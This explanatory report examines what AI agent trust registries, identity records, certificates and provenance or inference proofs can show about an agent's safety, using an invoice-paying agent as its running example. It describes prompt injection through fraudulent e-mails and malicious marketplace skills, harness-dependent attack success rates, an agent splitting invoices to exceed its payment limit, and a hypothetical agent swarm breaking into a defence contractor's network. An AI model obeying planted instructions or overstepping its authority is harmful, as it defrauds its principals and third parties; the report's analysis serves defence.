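# Certifying AI agents: what a trust registry can and cannot show about an agent's safety

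## Registries, certificates and the claim that an agent is safe

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools, permissions and instructions that let it act, for instance by sending a message, changing a file or moving money. Companies increasingly let agents deal with outsiders, some of which are agents themselves, and the outsiders must decide whether to cooperate. They can consult a trust registry, a lookup service that records who operates an agent, the address where it can be reached, which cryptographic keys it signs with and sometimes what earlier customers thought of it. They can also ask for a certificate, which an independent certifier issues after examining the agent against a published standard. Registry entries and certificates take seconds to check, and people readily take either as a sign that the agent is safe. Whether they are right to do so depends on what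 "safe" means and which agent it refers to.

### What an agent is made of

One example is an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads the company's e-mail, picks out the invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and pays it if the two agree. It is allowed to read the mailbox and the order records and to send suppliers up to $10,000 at a time. It makes about 2,000 payments a day, so it can pay out as much as $20 million a day, and no clerk could check each payment closely.

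Such an agent may pay a fraudster, perhaps one who has e-mailed a supplier's "new bank details". It may leak e-mail to someone with no right to read it. It may also exceed its payment authority, for example by splitting a $30,000 invoice into three that each fit under its limit. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that an agent that pays differs from one that only advises, because a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations. The company remains the legal principal.

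The language model inside this agent only produces text. The layer around it, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, does everything else. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) defines the harness as the prompts and software that govern what the model receives, which tools it can use and how it acts on the outside world. In the invoice agent, the harness fetches the e-mails, controls how much of each one the model receives, turns the model's output into an instruction to the bank, and blocks what the permissions forbid. The agent's configuration is the exact combination of model version, software, tools, permissions and instructions.

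Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in safety because they are configured differently. Lee and colleagues tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a given compound more dangerous, both on their own and inside each of five harnesses for scientific work. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer in at least one of three tries to 2% of the plainly worded requests. That rose to 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent, but stayed at 2% inside STELLA. The newer GPT-6-Luna did no worse on plain requests inside any harness than on its own. However, an adaptive attack, in which a program rewords each request based on the model's previous answers, succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. A harness can also make a model safer. The same attack succeeded less often against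 GPT-5.2 inside CACTUS than outside it.

Those percentages come from chemistry questions and should not be applied to tasks such as processing invoices. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test. It uses 128 simulated workflows, each with a legitimate task from the agent's owner and a hostile instruction planted in material the agent reads along the way. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the agent may obey the planted text as if its owner had written it. Some cases use e-mails that try to draw out confidential data, and others involve payments and refunds. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of runs on a harness called OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot, while it finished the legitimate task in more than 92% of runs on all three. Another language model graded the runs. On a sample, it agreed with fixed, rule-based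 checks about attack success 89.7% of the time, and the remaining error is too small to explain the 42-point gap between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

The ranking of models also changed between harnesses. GLM-5.2 was the safest model on Nanobot, and MiniMax M3 was the safest on the other two, so a buyer who chose a model by its score on one harness could choose badly for another.

Skill is also a poor guide to safety. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol ran in the same harness and both passed 97.2% of the tasks that measure only competence, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

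It is still unclear which part of a harness makes the difference. Lee and colleagues name the system instructions, added context, repeated calls to the model and tools as candidates, but did not separate their effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, and it also attributes the effects to each scaffold as a whole. Until someone can say which parts are harmless to change, anyone vouching for an agent has to vouch for its whole configuration.

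### Who vouches, and for what

The relying party is the person, company or agent that uses a record to decide whether to deal with an agent. For the invoice agent, this may be the bank that executes its instructions, a supplier that answers its queries about an order, or the company itself if it bought the agent from a vendor. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document about how one computer checks the state of another, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice the relying party makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system itself.

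Registries provide information for that choice. In the narrow sense used in *ToIP Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (2026), a specification from the digital identity industry group Trust Over IP, a trust registry holds statements by an authority about other parties. A relying party can query it to check whether authority A has authorised B to take a certain action on a certain resource, as an association of motor vehicle administrators authorises a state's motor vehicle department to issue driving licences. It can also check whether A recognises B as an authority in its own right. Registries of AI agents often hold less formal information as well, such as descriptions of skills, customer ratings and links to test reports.

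Several of these records are attestations, that is, signed statements by a named party that something is so. The word has a stricter use in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, where an attestation must rest on a decision that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements. An endorsement asks for less. It is a statement by a client, a peer or an organisation in an agent's favour, with or without any examination behind it. (Birkholz and colleagues use "endorsement" more narrowly, mostly for a manufacturer's assurance about what its device can do.)

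ISO/IEC defines certification as attestation by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user in what is being certified. So neither the invoice agent's vendor nor the company that wants to use the agent can certify it. In accreditation, a higher body confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of examination. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

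Most people know certification from standards for how an organisation runs itself. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, lists quality management and information security among its examples. Certification of agents is newer, and AIUC-1 is one of the standards in use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent's certificate include the conditions of the examination, the scenarios the certifier ran, the result of each, the verdict, the date, and a signature that ties all this to one version of the agent.

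### The form of a safety claim

A verdict of "safe" needs filling out before anyone can test it. Written in full, a safety claim has six terms:

Configuration C, in operating conditions E, causes harm H at most at rate p over period T, held with confidence q.

Engineers outside AI use much the same form. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on the value of a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. (A December 2025 edition replaced that text and revised some definitions.) A claim about the invoice agent might read as follows.

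| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| C, configuration | One named model version and one release of the harness; read access to the mailbox and order records; a payment tool capped at $10,000; one fixed set of instructions |
| E, operating conditions | Invoices from approved suppliers, about 2,000 payments a day, and a mailbox open to outsiders, some of whom will try to cheat the agent |
| H, harm | A payment to a fraudster |
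| p, rate | 1 in 100,000 payments |
| T, period | 90 days of operation |
| q, confidence | 95% |

The agent makes 180,000 payments in that period. The claim can therefore be true while the agent sends, on average, up to 1.8 payments to fraudsters, worth at most $18,000 together. Whether to accept such a loss is a business decision, and the claim at least provides a figure for making it. Leaked e-mail and payments beyond the agent's authority each need a separate claim, probably with a rate per message handled in the case of e-mail. Evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

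The operating conditions are the easiest part of a safety claim to forget. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test of agents over long conversations, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. If only honest suppliers have written to an agent, its record of never paying a fraudster is very little evidence of how it would behave with a mailbox that anyone can write to.

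Both p and q are probabilities, but the rate p describes the agent, while the confidence q describes the support for the claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns structured arguments called safety cases, a confidence of 1 means complete confidence that the argument adequately supports the claim, and 0 means none. If two certifiers both put forward a rate of 1 in 100,000, one after a week of testing and the other after a year, they should attach different values of q to it.

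Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to write such a claim for a fictional robotics company that lets an AI agent write its product code. The claim covers Gemini 2.5 with the company's own scaffold and permissions, but the company does not vouch for the base model as supplied. The period is three months, and the target for unacceptable harm, p, is 1 in 10,000. Among the open objections to their own case, they list that the target has no derivation and no confidence assessment, which leaves q without a value.

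### Five questions about an agent

A relying party that meets the invoice agent for the first time may want to know five things, and different records bear on each.

1. Who is this? A registry entry can name the company that operates the agent and list the key with which the agent signs.
2. What software is it? A provenance record, signed by whoever built the agent, can give the model version and the origin of the code.
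3. What do others report? Suppliers may have left ratings, or an industry body may have endorsed the agent.
4. What did an examiner find? A certificate might record that in March a certifier sent the agent 5,000 test invoices, 200 of them forged, and that it paid one of the forgeries.
5. How will it behave? Here the relying party wants to know about the payments the agent has yet to make.

Identity, software, reports and test findings all concern the present or the past, so in principle each could have been settled by today. The safety claim is about only the fifth question, how the agent will behave over the next 90 days, which can't be settled yet. ISO/IEC uses separate terms for the two situations. Verification is "confirmation of truthfulness" and applies to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Validation is "confirmation of plausibility" and applies to an intended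 future use. A relying party with true answers to the first four questions therefore still has to infer from them how the agent will behave.

### Why relying parties want a shortcut

Few relying parties can do that reasoning for themselves. The bank has moments to accept or refuse a payment instruction, and the supplier cannot see the model, prompts or permissions of somebody else's agent. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that merchants and banks cannot reliably tell a legitimate purchase from a malicious one without verified human approval behind each agent. Shikiar compares such verification to the browser padlock, which gave shoppers a reason to enter a card number on a stranger's website. Shikiar wants each agent to have a verifiable identity,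 a defined scope of authority, and a person to whom every action can be traced and who can withdraw that authority at any time.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver a quick answer. In the passport model, a checker examines a system once and gives it a result to show to many relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the system's evidence to the checker, which returns a verdict. With a passport, a relying party such as a bank doesn't need to contact the checker during a payment.

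One of the two jobs registries already do well is making agents findable. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs. In one, an operator publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on its own website that describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. In another, the MCP Registry, publishers of tools for agents log in with an established account and must prove that they control a company's domain name before using it. A third lets users search for agents by skill. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is an internal company directory with access rules. Public blockchain registries under the ERC-8004 standard also let users discover agents they have no earlier relationship with, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

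The other job is to make operators answerable. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would have the state keep a register of the legal entities through which agents transact, with each entity's owners and public keys. A counterparty could then check an agent's signature against the register in milliseconds, while the same check between human-run firms can take days. If the invoice agent sent a supplier's money to the wrong account, the register would give the supplier the name of a company that must put it right. An operator that knows its name is on file also has a reason to watch what its agent does.

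## Identity records: what registration and a valid signature prove

An identity record ties a name to a cryptographic key, so a bank or supplier can check which registered party it is dealing with. How useful the record is depends on what the registry checked before accepting the name and who is accountable for the registered party.

### From a key pair to a verified agent

Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent owns the domain abc.com and wants its suppliers' systems to recognise the agent. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a full procedure for this in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*. They built a prototype and tried it on an Alibaba Cloud agent platform. For the invoice agent, the procedure works as follows.

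1. **Key pair.** The company generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Only the private key can produce a signature that passes a check against the public key.
2. **Request.** The company sends the registry its domain name, the public key and a description of the agent, including its version, address and skills.
3. **Domain check.** The registry asks the company to place a given value in abc.com's records in the DNS, the internet's directory of names. Only someone who controls the domain can do that.
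4. **Entry.** The registry adds its own suffix to the domain, which turns abc.com into abc.com.atiagent.cn. It issues certificates that tie this name to the public key, notes the registration in a log that outsiders can inspect, and publishes the agent card.
5. **Lookup.** A supplier's system queries a resolver, a search service that keeps copies of the registries' entries. The resolver leaves out expired and revoked entries and returns the agent's card and certificates.
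6. **Challenge and signature.** The supplier's system sends the agent fresh random data, the agent signs it with the private key, and the supplier's system checks the signature against the public key. Since the data is new each time, an eavesdropper gains nothing by replaying an old signature.
7. **Chain to a root.** The supplier's system checks which authority signed the agent's certificate, then which authority vouched for that one, until it reaches a root authority it already trusts.

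If every check passes, the signer had the private key, and the registry had linked that key to someone who controlled abc.com. The supplier still doesn't know why the agent signed. In the invoice agent, the harness would probably hold the key and sign any payment instructions the model writes within its permissions. If a fraudster's e-mail causes the model to use "new bank details", the bank receives a validly signed instruction to pay the fraudster. A thief who copies the private key can also sign as the agent until someone notices.

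Registration in the prototype took 58 milliseconds on average, including the domain check, which is too short to test the agent on even one task, such as processing an invoice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still produce unsafe outputs or misuse its tools, and recommend monitoring its behaviour separately.

### What different registries check

The root in their design keeps a list of authorised registries, not records of individual agents, and it warns resolvers when a registry is found to be compromised or malicious. This spreads the work across registries, and the prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. But a registry with lax checks can admit impostors until the root removes it from the list.

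ERC-8004, the blockchain standard, has no such gatekeeper. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in use since January 2026, which has three registries on each blockchain.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token, which is a transferable blockchain entry owned by whoever controls a given address. The token can point to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere, with the agent's name, description and services. The reputation registry holds feedback from anyone except the agent's owner or operators. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this registry cannot yet serve as a trust signal. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the job with its own money at stake, prove mathematically that a computation ran correctly, or use secure hardware to attest that it did.

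The validation registry would be the most useful of these to a relying party, but it had not reached the main networks by May 13, 2026, when Xiong and colleagues stopped collecting data. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while its designers finished the secure-hardware part. A deployment for another blockchain, 0G, was accepted into the standard's official code repository on June 11, but 0G Labs (2026) names only the identity and reputation registries as live there. 0G's documentation, *ERC-8004*, describes validation as "still evolving".

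The rest of the record is mostly the owner's own description. *ERC-8004*, a draft of the Ethereum standard, says the protocol can't guarantee that the capabilities an agent advertises are "functional and non-malicious". A signature from the owner's address doesn't prove a real-world name either. Anyone could register a token and write "abc.com's invoice agent" in the file. To address this, an early draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) suggested that the agent card on the company's own website should list the agent's registrations, with proof that the company controls the address. The draft left it to users to compare the card with the registration.

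The legal register in *How to Count AIs* starts from the owner instead. It would list "A-corps", short for algorithmic corporations, which people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would have to disclose its owners. It would act only by presenting a digital certificate, so an action taken without one would not legally be its own. Any action taken with the certificate would legally belong to the A-corp, even if a subordinate agent had overstepped its instructions.

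| | ERC-8004 | Root-authorised registry | A-corp register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Anyone who pays the transaction fee | Anyone who proves control of a domain or similar identifier | An entity with disclosed human owners |
| Where a valid signature leads | A blockchain address | A domain, or another identifier the registry has checked | A legal entity and its owners |
| What may still be missing | The owner's name | A person or company to sue | Enough money to pay for the harm |

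### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is the only one of these with a large public record. Xiong and colleagues collected all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from ERC-8004's launch on each chain to May 13, 2026. They then tried to fetch each agent's registration file and checked for the standard's required label and at least one declared service.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
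|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to any file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had both a valid file and a declared service. Most of the rest look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all registrations. Owners who add a missing link usually do so within a day, so older registrations without one will probably never get one. Among the 98,702 agents with a usable description, there were only 14,530 distinct texts.

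The 7% figure could be too low or too high as the share of agents that work. It could be too low because the label in an agent's file had to match the standard exactly, so a working agent with a sloppy file failed. A quarter of Base's agents failed this check. The figure could be too high because a declared service is only an address in a file and may not work. ASPERN, which sells data on agents, reports on its live counter that 683 of the 2,579 agent hosts it contacted answered. The counter also shows 941,317 ERC-8004 registrations, of which 22% have a readable card. It may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so comparing the two totals doesn't measure growth, but both sources suggest that most entries have no working agent behind them. Gong cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

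None of this means that the remaining agents are dangerous or that the standard fails at its purpose. Reserving a name before using it is legitimate. But registration gives a relying party little evidence of quality, because thousands of empty entries are also registered. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide the empty entries.

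### The precedent of web certificates

Identity checks stop impersonation. If a fraudster writes to a supplier as "abc.com's accounts agent", the supplier can demand a signature, which the fraudster can't produce without abc.com's key. A verified identity may also give the supplier someone to hold liable, and it gives the registry a specific entry to revoke if the agent misbehaves.

The web has offered much the same protection for decades. A website's certificate ties its domain name to a public key, and a browser follows the certificate's chain to a root it already trusts. The most common kind of certificate only requires the site's operator to prove control of the domain, often by the same DNS check that Zhang and colleagues use. A fraudster who buys abc-billing.com can pass this check without faking anything, and the victim's browser then makes an encrypted, authenticated connection to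 the fraudster.

So the padlock, which Shikiar holds up as a model for agents, is a mixed precedent. It marked an encrypted connection, which kept strangers on the network from reading a shopper's card number. Many shoppers took it to mean that the shop was honest, but web certificates authenticate "domains, not conduct", as Xiong and colleagues put it. When Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would drop the icon, it gave this misunderstanding as a reason and noted that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections and so displayed the padlock too.

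Proof of identity shows even less about an agent's safety than about a website's. A phishing site is built to deceive, and someone who reads the domain name carefully may spot it. The invoice agent can have the right name, an honest owner and a valid certificate, and still pay a fraudster because of one e-mail.

### Whether accountability changes conduct

The best argument for identity records is that operators who can be found will take more care. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reports that Cerf, one of the internet's founding engineers, has joined a project to show who stands behind each agent. *How to Count AIs* draws on the ordinary economics of liability. In a simple version of that reasoning, an operator saves money by taking a precaution only if

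cost of the precaution < r × f × min(L, A)

Here r is how much the precaution lowers the chance of harm, f is the chance that the victims find the operator and win their claim, L is the loss, and A is the money they can collect from the operator. The victims can collect no more than the smaller of L and A.

Suppose a better fraud check for the invoice agent costs $100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million loss by 10 percentage points. An operator that would certainly have to pay for the whole loss saves an expected $500,000 a year, so it buys the check. If victims have only a one-in-ten chance of finding the operator and making it pay, the expected saving falls to $50,000, which is less than the check costs, so the operator doesn't buy it. This calculation leaves out criminal penalties and lost customers, but those also depend largely on somebody knowing who the operator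 is. Registration can therefore change an operator's conduct by raising the chance that victims find it and make it pay, and it probably does so for a solvent company with a reputation to protect.

An anonymous operator escapes this pressure. An ERC-8004 entry leads to a blockchain address, and unless some other record connects that address to a person, f stays close to zero. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity (an identifier that persists on the blockchain) from economic identity, and finds that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity on-chain. An operator that has ruined one identifier's reputation can register another for a transaction fee.

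Identifying an operator is of little use to a victim if the operator can't pay. The operator in the example has only $200,000 to lose, so a check that costs $100,000 saves it an expected $20,000. The A-corp proposal would generally keep the limited liability of ordinary companies, so owners would risk only what they had put in. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect this to encourage people to register, and note that courts can already hold a company's owners liable in some cases. They are open to stricter liability if experience shows it is needed. A deposit that the operator loses after misconduct is a more direct remedy. *Tempting the Agent* describes one that rises with the volume the agent handles. The invoice agent can pay out $20 million a day, so a deposit large enough to cover even one bad day would be very expensive.

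Some operators don't know what their agents are doing. *How to Count AIs* imagines a user who accepts an agent's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The agent enlists other agents, and together they get onto a defence contractor's network. The FBI uses the agent's identity to find the user, who had approved only a faster connection. No precaution within the user's reach would have helped much, so r is close to zero, and Arbel and colleagues accept that liability deters nobody in such a case. A known identity is more useful the next time, because a complaint that reaches the operator tells them what their agent has done.

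They also answer that penalties could deter the agents themselves. An A-corp that causes harm would lose money and computing power, which the agents running it need for their goals, so those agents should take care and supervise their subordinates. This might work on an agent that pursues stable goals and foresees the penalty. It is much less convincing for an invoice agent that obeys a hidden instruction without weighing the penalty. At most, the threat of a penalty might have led a managing agent above it to pay for better defences beforehand.

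### When an identity changes hands

An agent registered to an accountable operator may later belong to someone else, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable by design. An owner can sell one much like any other blockchain collectible, and the identity keeps its number and the feedback attached to it. The contract clears the agent's payment address on transfer, so money for the new owner doesn't go to the old one by default. But a fraudster could still buy a well-regarded invoice agent's identity and connect a different agent to it.

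Many identity transfers have no malicious purpose. Xiong and colleagues traced one account, associated with the platform Nookplot, that received 6,975 identities at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Other platforms keep the tokens in a shared contract while someone else runs the agents. In both cases, the address that registered an agent does not reliably show who operates it now.

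The blockchain records each transfer, so a relying party can look up the date of the last one and give less weight to anything older. But the blockchain doesn't show private sales of the key or of the company that owns the key. The A-corp register would partly close this gap, because a change of ownership would take effect only once it appeared in the public record.

An operator can also replace the model or the instructions while keeping the same name and key. Gong argues that an agent's identity should bind its operator, address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' registry does bind the version, but how useful that is depends on evidence about the software itself.

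### Proof that the agent may act

Spending authority should be recorded separately from identity. A bank may know for certain that an instruction came from abc.com's invoice agent and still not know whether the company allowed that agent to make the payment. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians, the makers of the payment tool OmniClaw report that they had to separate the two. Their tool uses the registry to identify the other party, while a program under the human owner's control restricts the agent's spending through limits and a list of approved recipients. The agent never holds the keys.

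An A-corp would delegate authority with tokens, which are signed permissions. The agent with the master key could let one subordinate read network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and whether the requested action fell within the token's limits, without needing to know which copy of which model sent the request.

Delegation gets harder when a third party holds the signing key. One developer in the forum thread describes companies that have a regulated custodian sign their payments. The payments go through, but the registry credits the agent's history to the custodian's key, so the company loses that history if it changes custodian. Other participants have drafted a standard, ERC-8226, under which an identified principal grants an agent authority with a defined scope, a spending cap and an end date. Before a transfer, the asset's software would check that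 the principal is eligible and that the grant is still valid. The agent's authority would come from the grant, regardless of whose key signs the payment.

For the invoice agent, a grant might cover payments to listed bank accounts only, up to $10,000 each and $25,000 per supplier per week, until December 31. If the agent split a $30,000 invoice into three payments of $10,000 in one week, the bank would refuse the third. It would also refuse a payment to a fraudster's "new bank details", unless the fraudster had already got that account onto the list. The agent would be just as easy to fool, but each mistake could cost less, as long as the bank enforces the limits and the agent cannot change them.

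## Provenance records: what they prove about an agent's origin and execution

Provenance records give evidence about the software behind an agent's actions. Some show where a file came from and how its publisher built it, and others show that a computer ran a particular program on a particular input. Without such records, a bank can know whose agent sent a payment instruction and how much that agent may spend, but not know what software produced the instruction.

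### Hashes, signatures and build records

The simplest record is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. If a vendor publishes the hash of one release of the invoice agent's harness, and the company computes the same hash from its own copy, the two files are identical, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern formula such as SHA-256. The match doesn't show whether the file is harmless. For example, a report by Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, includes the SHA-256 hash of a malicious add-on, which defenders can use to recognise the file.

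Code signing links a file's hash to a named publisher. The publisher signs the hash, and the verifier checks the signature and the publisher's certificate. If the check passes, someone with the publisher's key signed exactly this file. Keys that last for years can leak, so Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, uses short-lived keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes, and the signature goes into a public log. The verifier checks that the expected account signed and that the log entry falls within those minutes. A thief now has to take over the account, and its owner can find the forged signature in the log.

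A provenance record describes how the publisher made a file, which a signature alone doesn't show. Programmers write source code, and a build system turns it into the program that customers run. SLSA, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a signed record of that step. The build system records the hash of the finished program, the exact version of the source, the settings, the outside code it used and its own identity. A verifier compares the hash with that of its own file, and the source and build system with the ones it expects. If everything matches, the verifier has a record from a build system it trusts that this file was made from that source. At SLSA's highest build level, the system must also keep its signing key out of reach of the developer's build scripts, which makes the record hard for the developer to forge.

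SLSA's records use a format called in-toto, which can also cover a longer chain of work. The project's owner signs a list of steps, such as review, test and build, that names who may carry out each one. Those people or machines sign the hashes of the files they received and passed on. The verifier checks that the right party signed each step and that the files leaving one step are the same files entering the next. This can reveal that someone swapped a file between steps, but not that a reviewer approved bad code.

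A large model can fill dozens of files, so in model signing the publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If a buyer's own hashes match those in the manifest, the buyer has the weights (the numbers that make up the model) as the publisher released them.

A component list, or software bill of materials, lists the parts inside a product with their versions and suppliers, and often their hashes. A verifier looks up each part in databases of known flaws. If the verifier finds no matches, no listed part had a published flaw on that day. The check does not cover parts that the list omits or that the program downloads later.

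### Sound records with harmful contents

In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update to its network-monitoring product, Orion, that had a valid SolarWinds signature but contained a back door. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, had broken into the build system. When an Orion build started, their malware replaced one source file with a version containing the back door, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result with its genuine key. The attackers went on to break into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count. Customers who checked the signature could confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but the check could not reveal the back door.

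A build record might not have helped either, because the compromised build system would have listed the clean source in the record and signed it. A second build on an independent machine would have produced a different hash and exposed the swap. But this check would not detect anything harmful that the author wrote into the source, because both builds would include it.

That was the situation on ClawHub, a marketplace of add-ons for OpenClaw, the harness on which planted instructions succeeded most often in *HarnessRisk*. The add-ons, called skills, are packages of instructions and code for tasks such as summarising videos. By default, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could upload one (The Hacker News, 2026). On February 1, 2026, the security firm Koi disclosed a campaign it named ClawHavoc. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, quotes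 Koi's count of 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, put the total at 1,184 by February 5, including skills the marketplace had already removed. Twelve accounts had uploaded them all, and two of those accounts had uploaded 1,067.

The attackers didn't need to forge any record of origin. An account called hightower6eu uploaded 677 of the skills, and ClawHub listed it as their author. One skill from another account, posing as a weather assistant, fetched the weather but also sent its owner's passwords for paid AI services to the attacker. Many others contained no malware, but their documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, included instructions to first install a "helper tool" that was malware. A component list for such a skill could be complete without mentioning the malware.

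Knowing the author helped investigators, because Antiy CERT could group the skills by account, but it didn't keep users safe. Sixty skills from one account were still available when the report came out, with a total of 14,285 downloads. ClawHub then began hiding any skill that three users had reported, which is a check on content, not origin. In May, Unit 42 found two more skills from a single account that distributed the ClawHavoc malware and targeted users of the trading site TradingView.

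### Three ways to prove a computation

All of these records describe files. The bank can't see which files the company's server has loaded, so even with a perfect build record, it must take the company's word for what is running. Engineers have three ways to let the bank verify this.

The first method uses an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When the enclave loads a program, the hardware hashes the code, then signs the hash and the program's output with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The bank checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved release. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the approved code produced the output, provided the enclave was not breached. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe enclaves as fast. But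 the bank must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. The method also works only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two common AI processors.

A cryptographic proof needs no trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes all the model's weights. For each prompt x and answer y, it then computes a proof that

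y = f(θ, x)

where f is the model's calculation and θ is the set of weights behind the commitment. A verifier checks the proof against the commitment, x and y, without having the weights.

A method called sumcheck lets a short check cover billions of multiplications. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Sumcheck tests a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the prover sends a simple polynomial and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a false polynomial passes a round with probability at most d/N, where N is the number of points to choose from. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for open models, N is about 2¹²⁴, so a cheating prover has practically no chance of passing.

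The prover has to do far more work than the verifier, although costs have fallen quickly.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Too slow for routine use |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Gives away secret weights after about 19,000 proofs |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1 second for about 111 tokens, in batches | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time and by default checks only one token of the answer |
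| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds for one proof | Small model |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. These times give only a rough ranking because the systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things.

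Cost may no longer be the main obstacle for the invoice agent. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At one request per payment, proving 2,000 payments a day would cost $128 and keep three graphics processors busy, for an agent that can pay out $20 million a day. Five requests per payment would cost five times as much. Delay is the larger problem, because the bank would have to wait a minute and a half for the proof and then spend 19 seconds checking it.

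Sable achieves exactness by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. Its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two Qwen3 models, scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed within two percentage points of the original's. Even so, a certifier who tested the original would have tested a slightly different model from the one in the proof.

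Some checks take less computation than a full proof but give relying parties less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value, and the verifier inspects a random path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. This check should catch a provider that runs a noticeably different model without disclosing it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, it is still an open problem whether such a check can stop a provider that invents the intermediate values.

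The third method is to run the computation again. On the Ethereum developers' forum, the makers of AgentChain describe a version with money at stake. A worker puts down a deposit and posts a result, which anyone may dispute within 24 to 48 hours. In a dispute, the two sides compare their records of the computation at several points, then repeat the comparison within the stretch where they first disagree. If they divide the stretch into eight parts each round, 11 rounds are enough to find a single disputed step among 4 billion. A program on the blockchain then carries out that step, and the loser forfeits the deposit. ERC-8004's validation registry would be one place to post the outcome.

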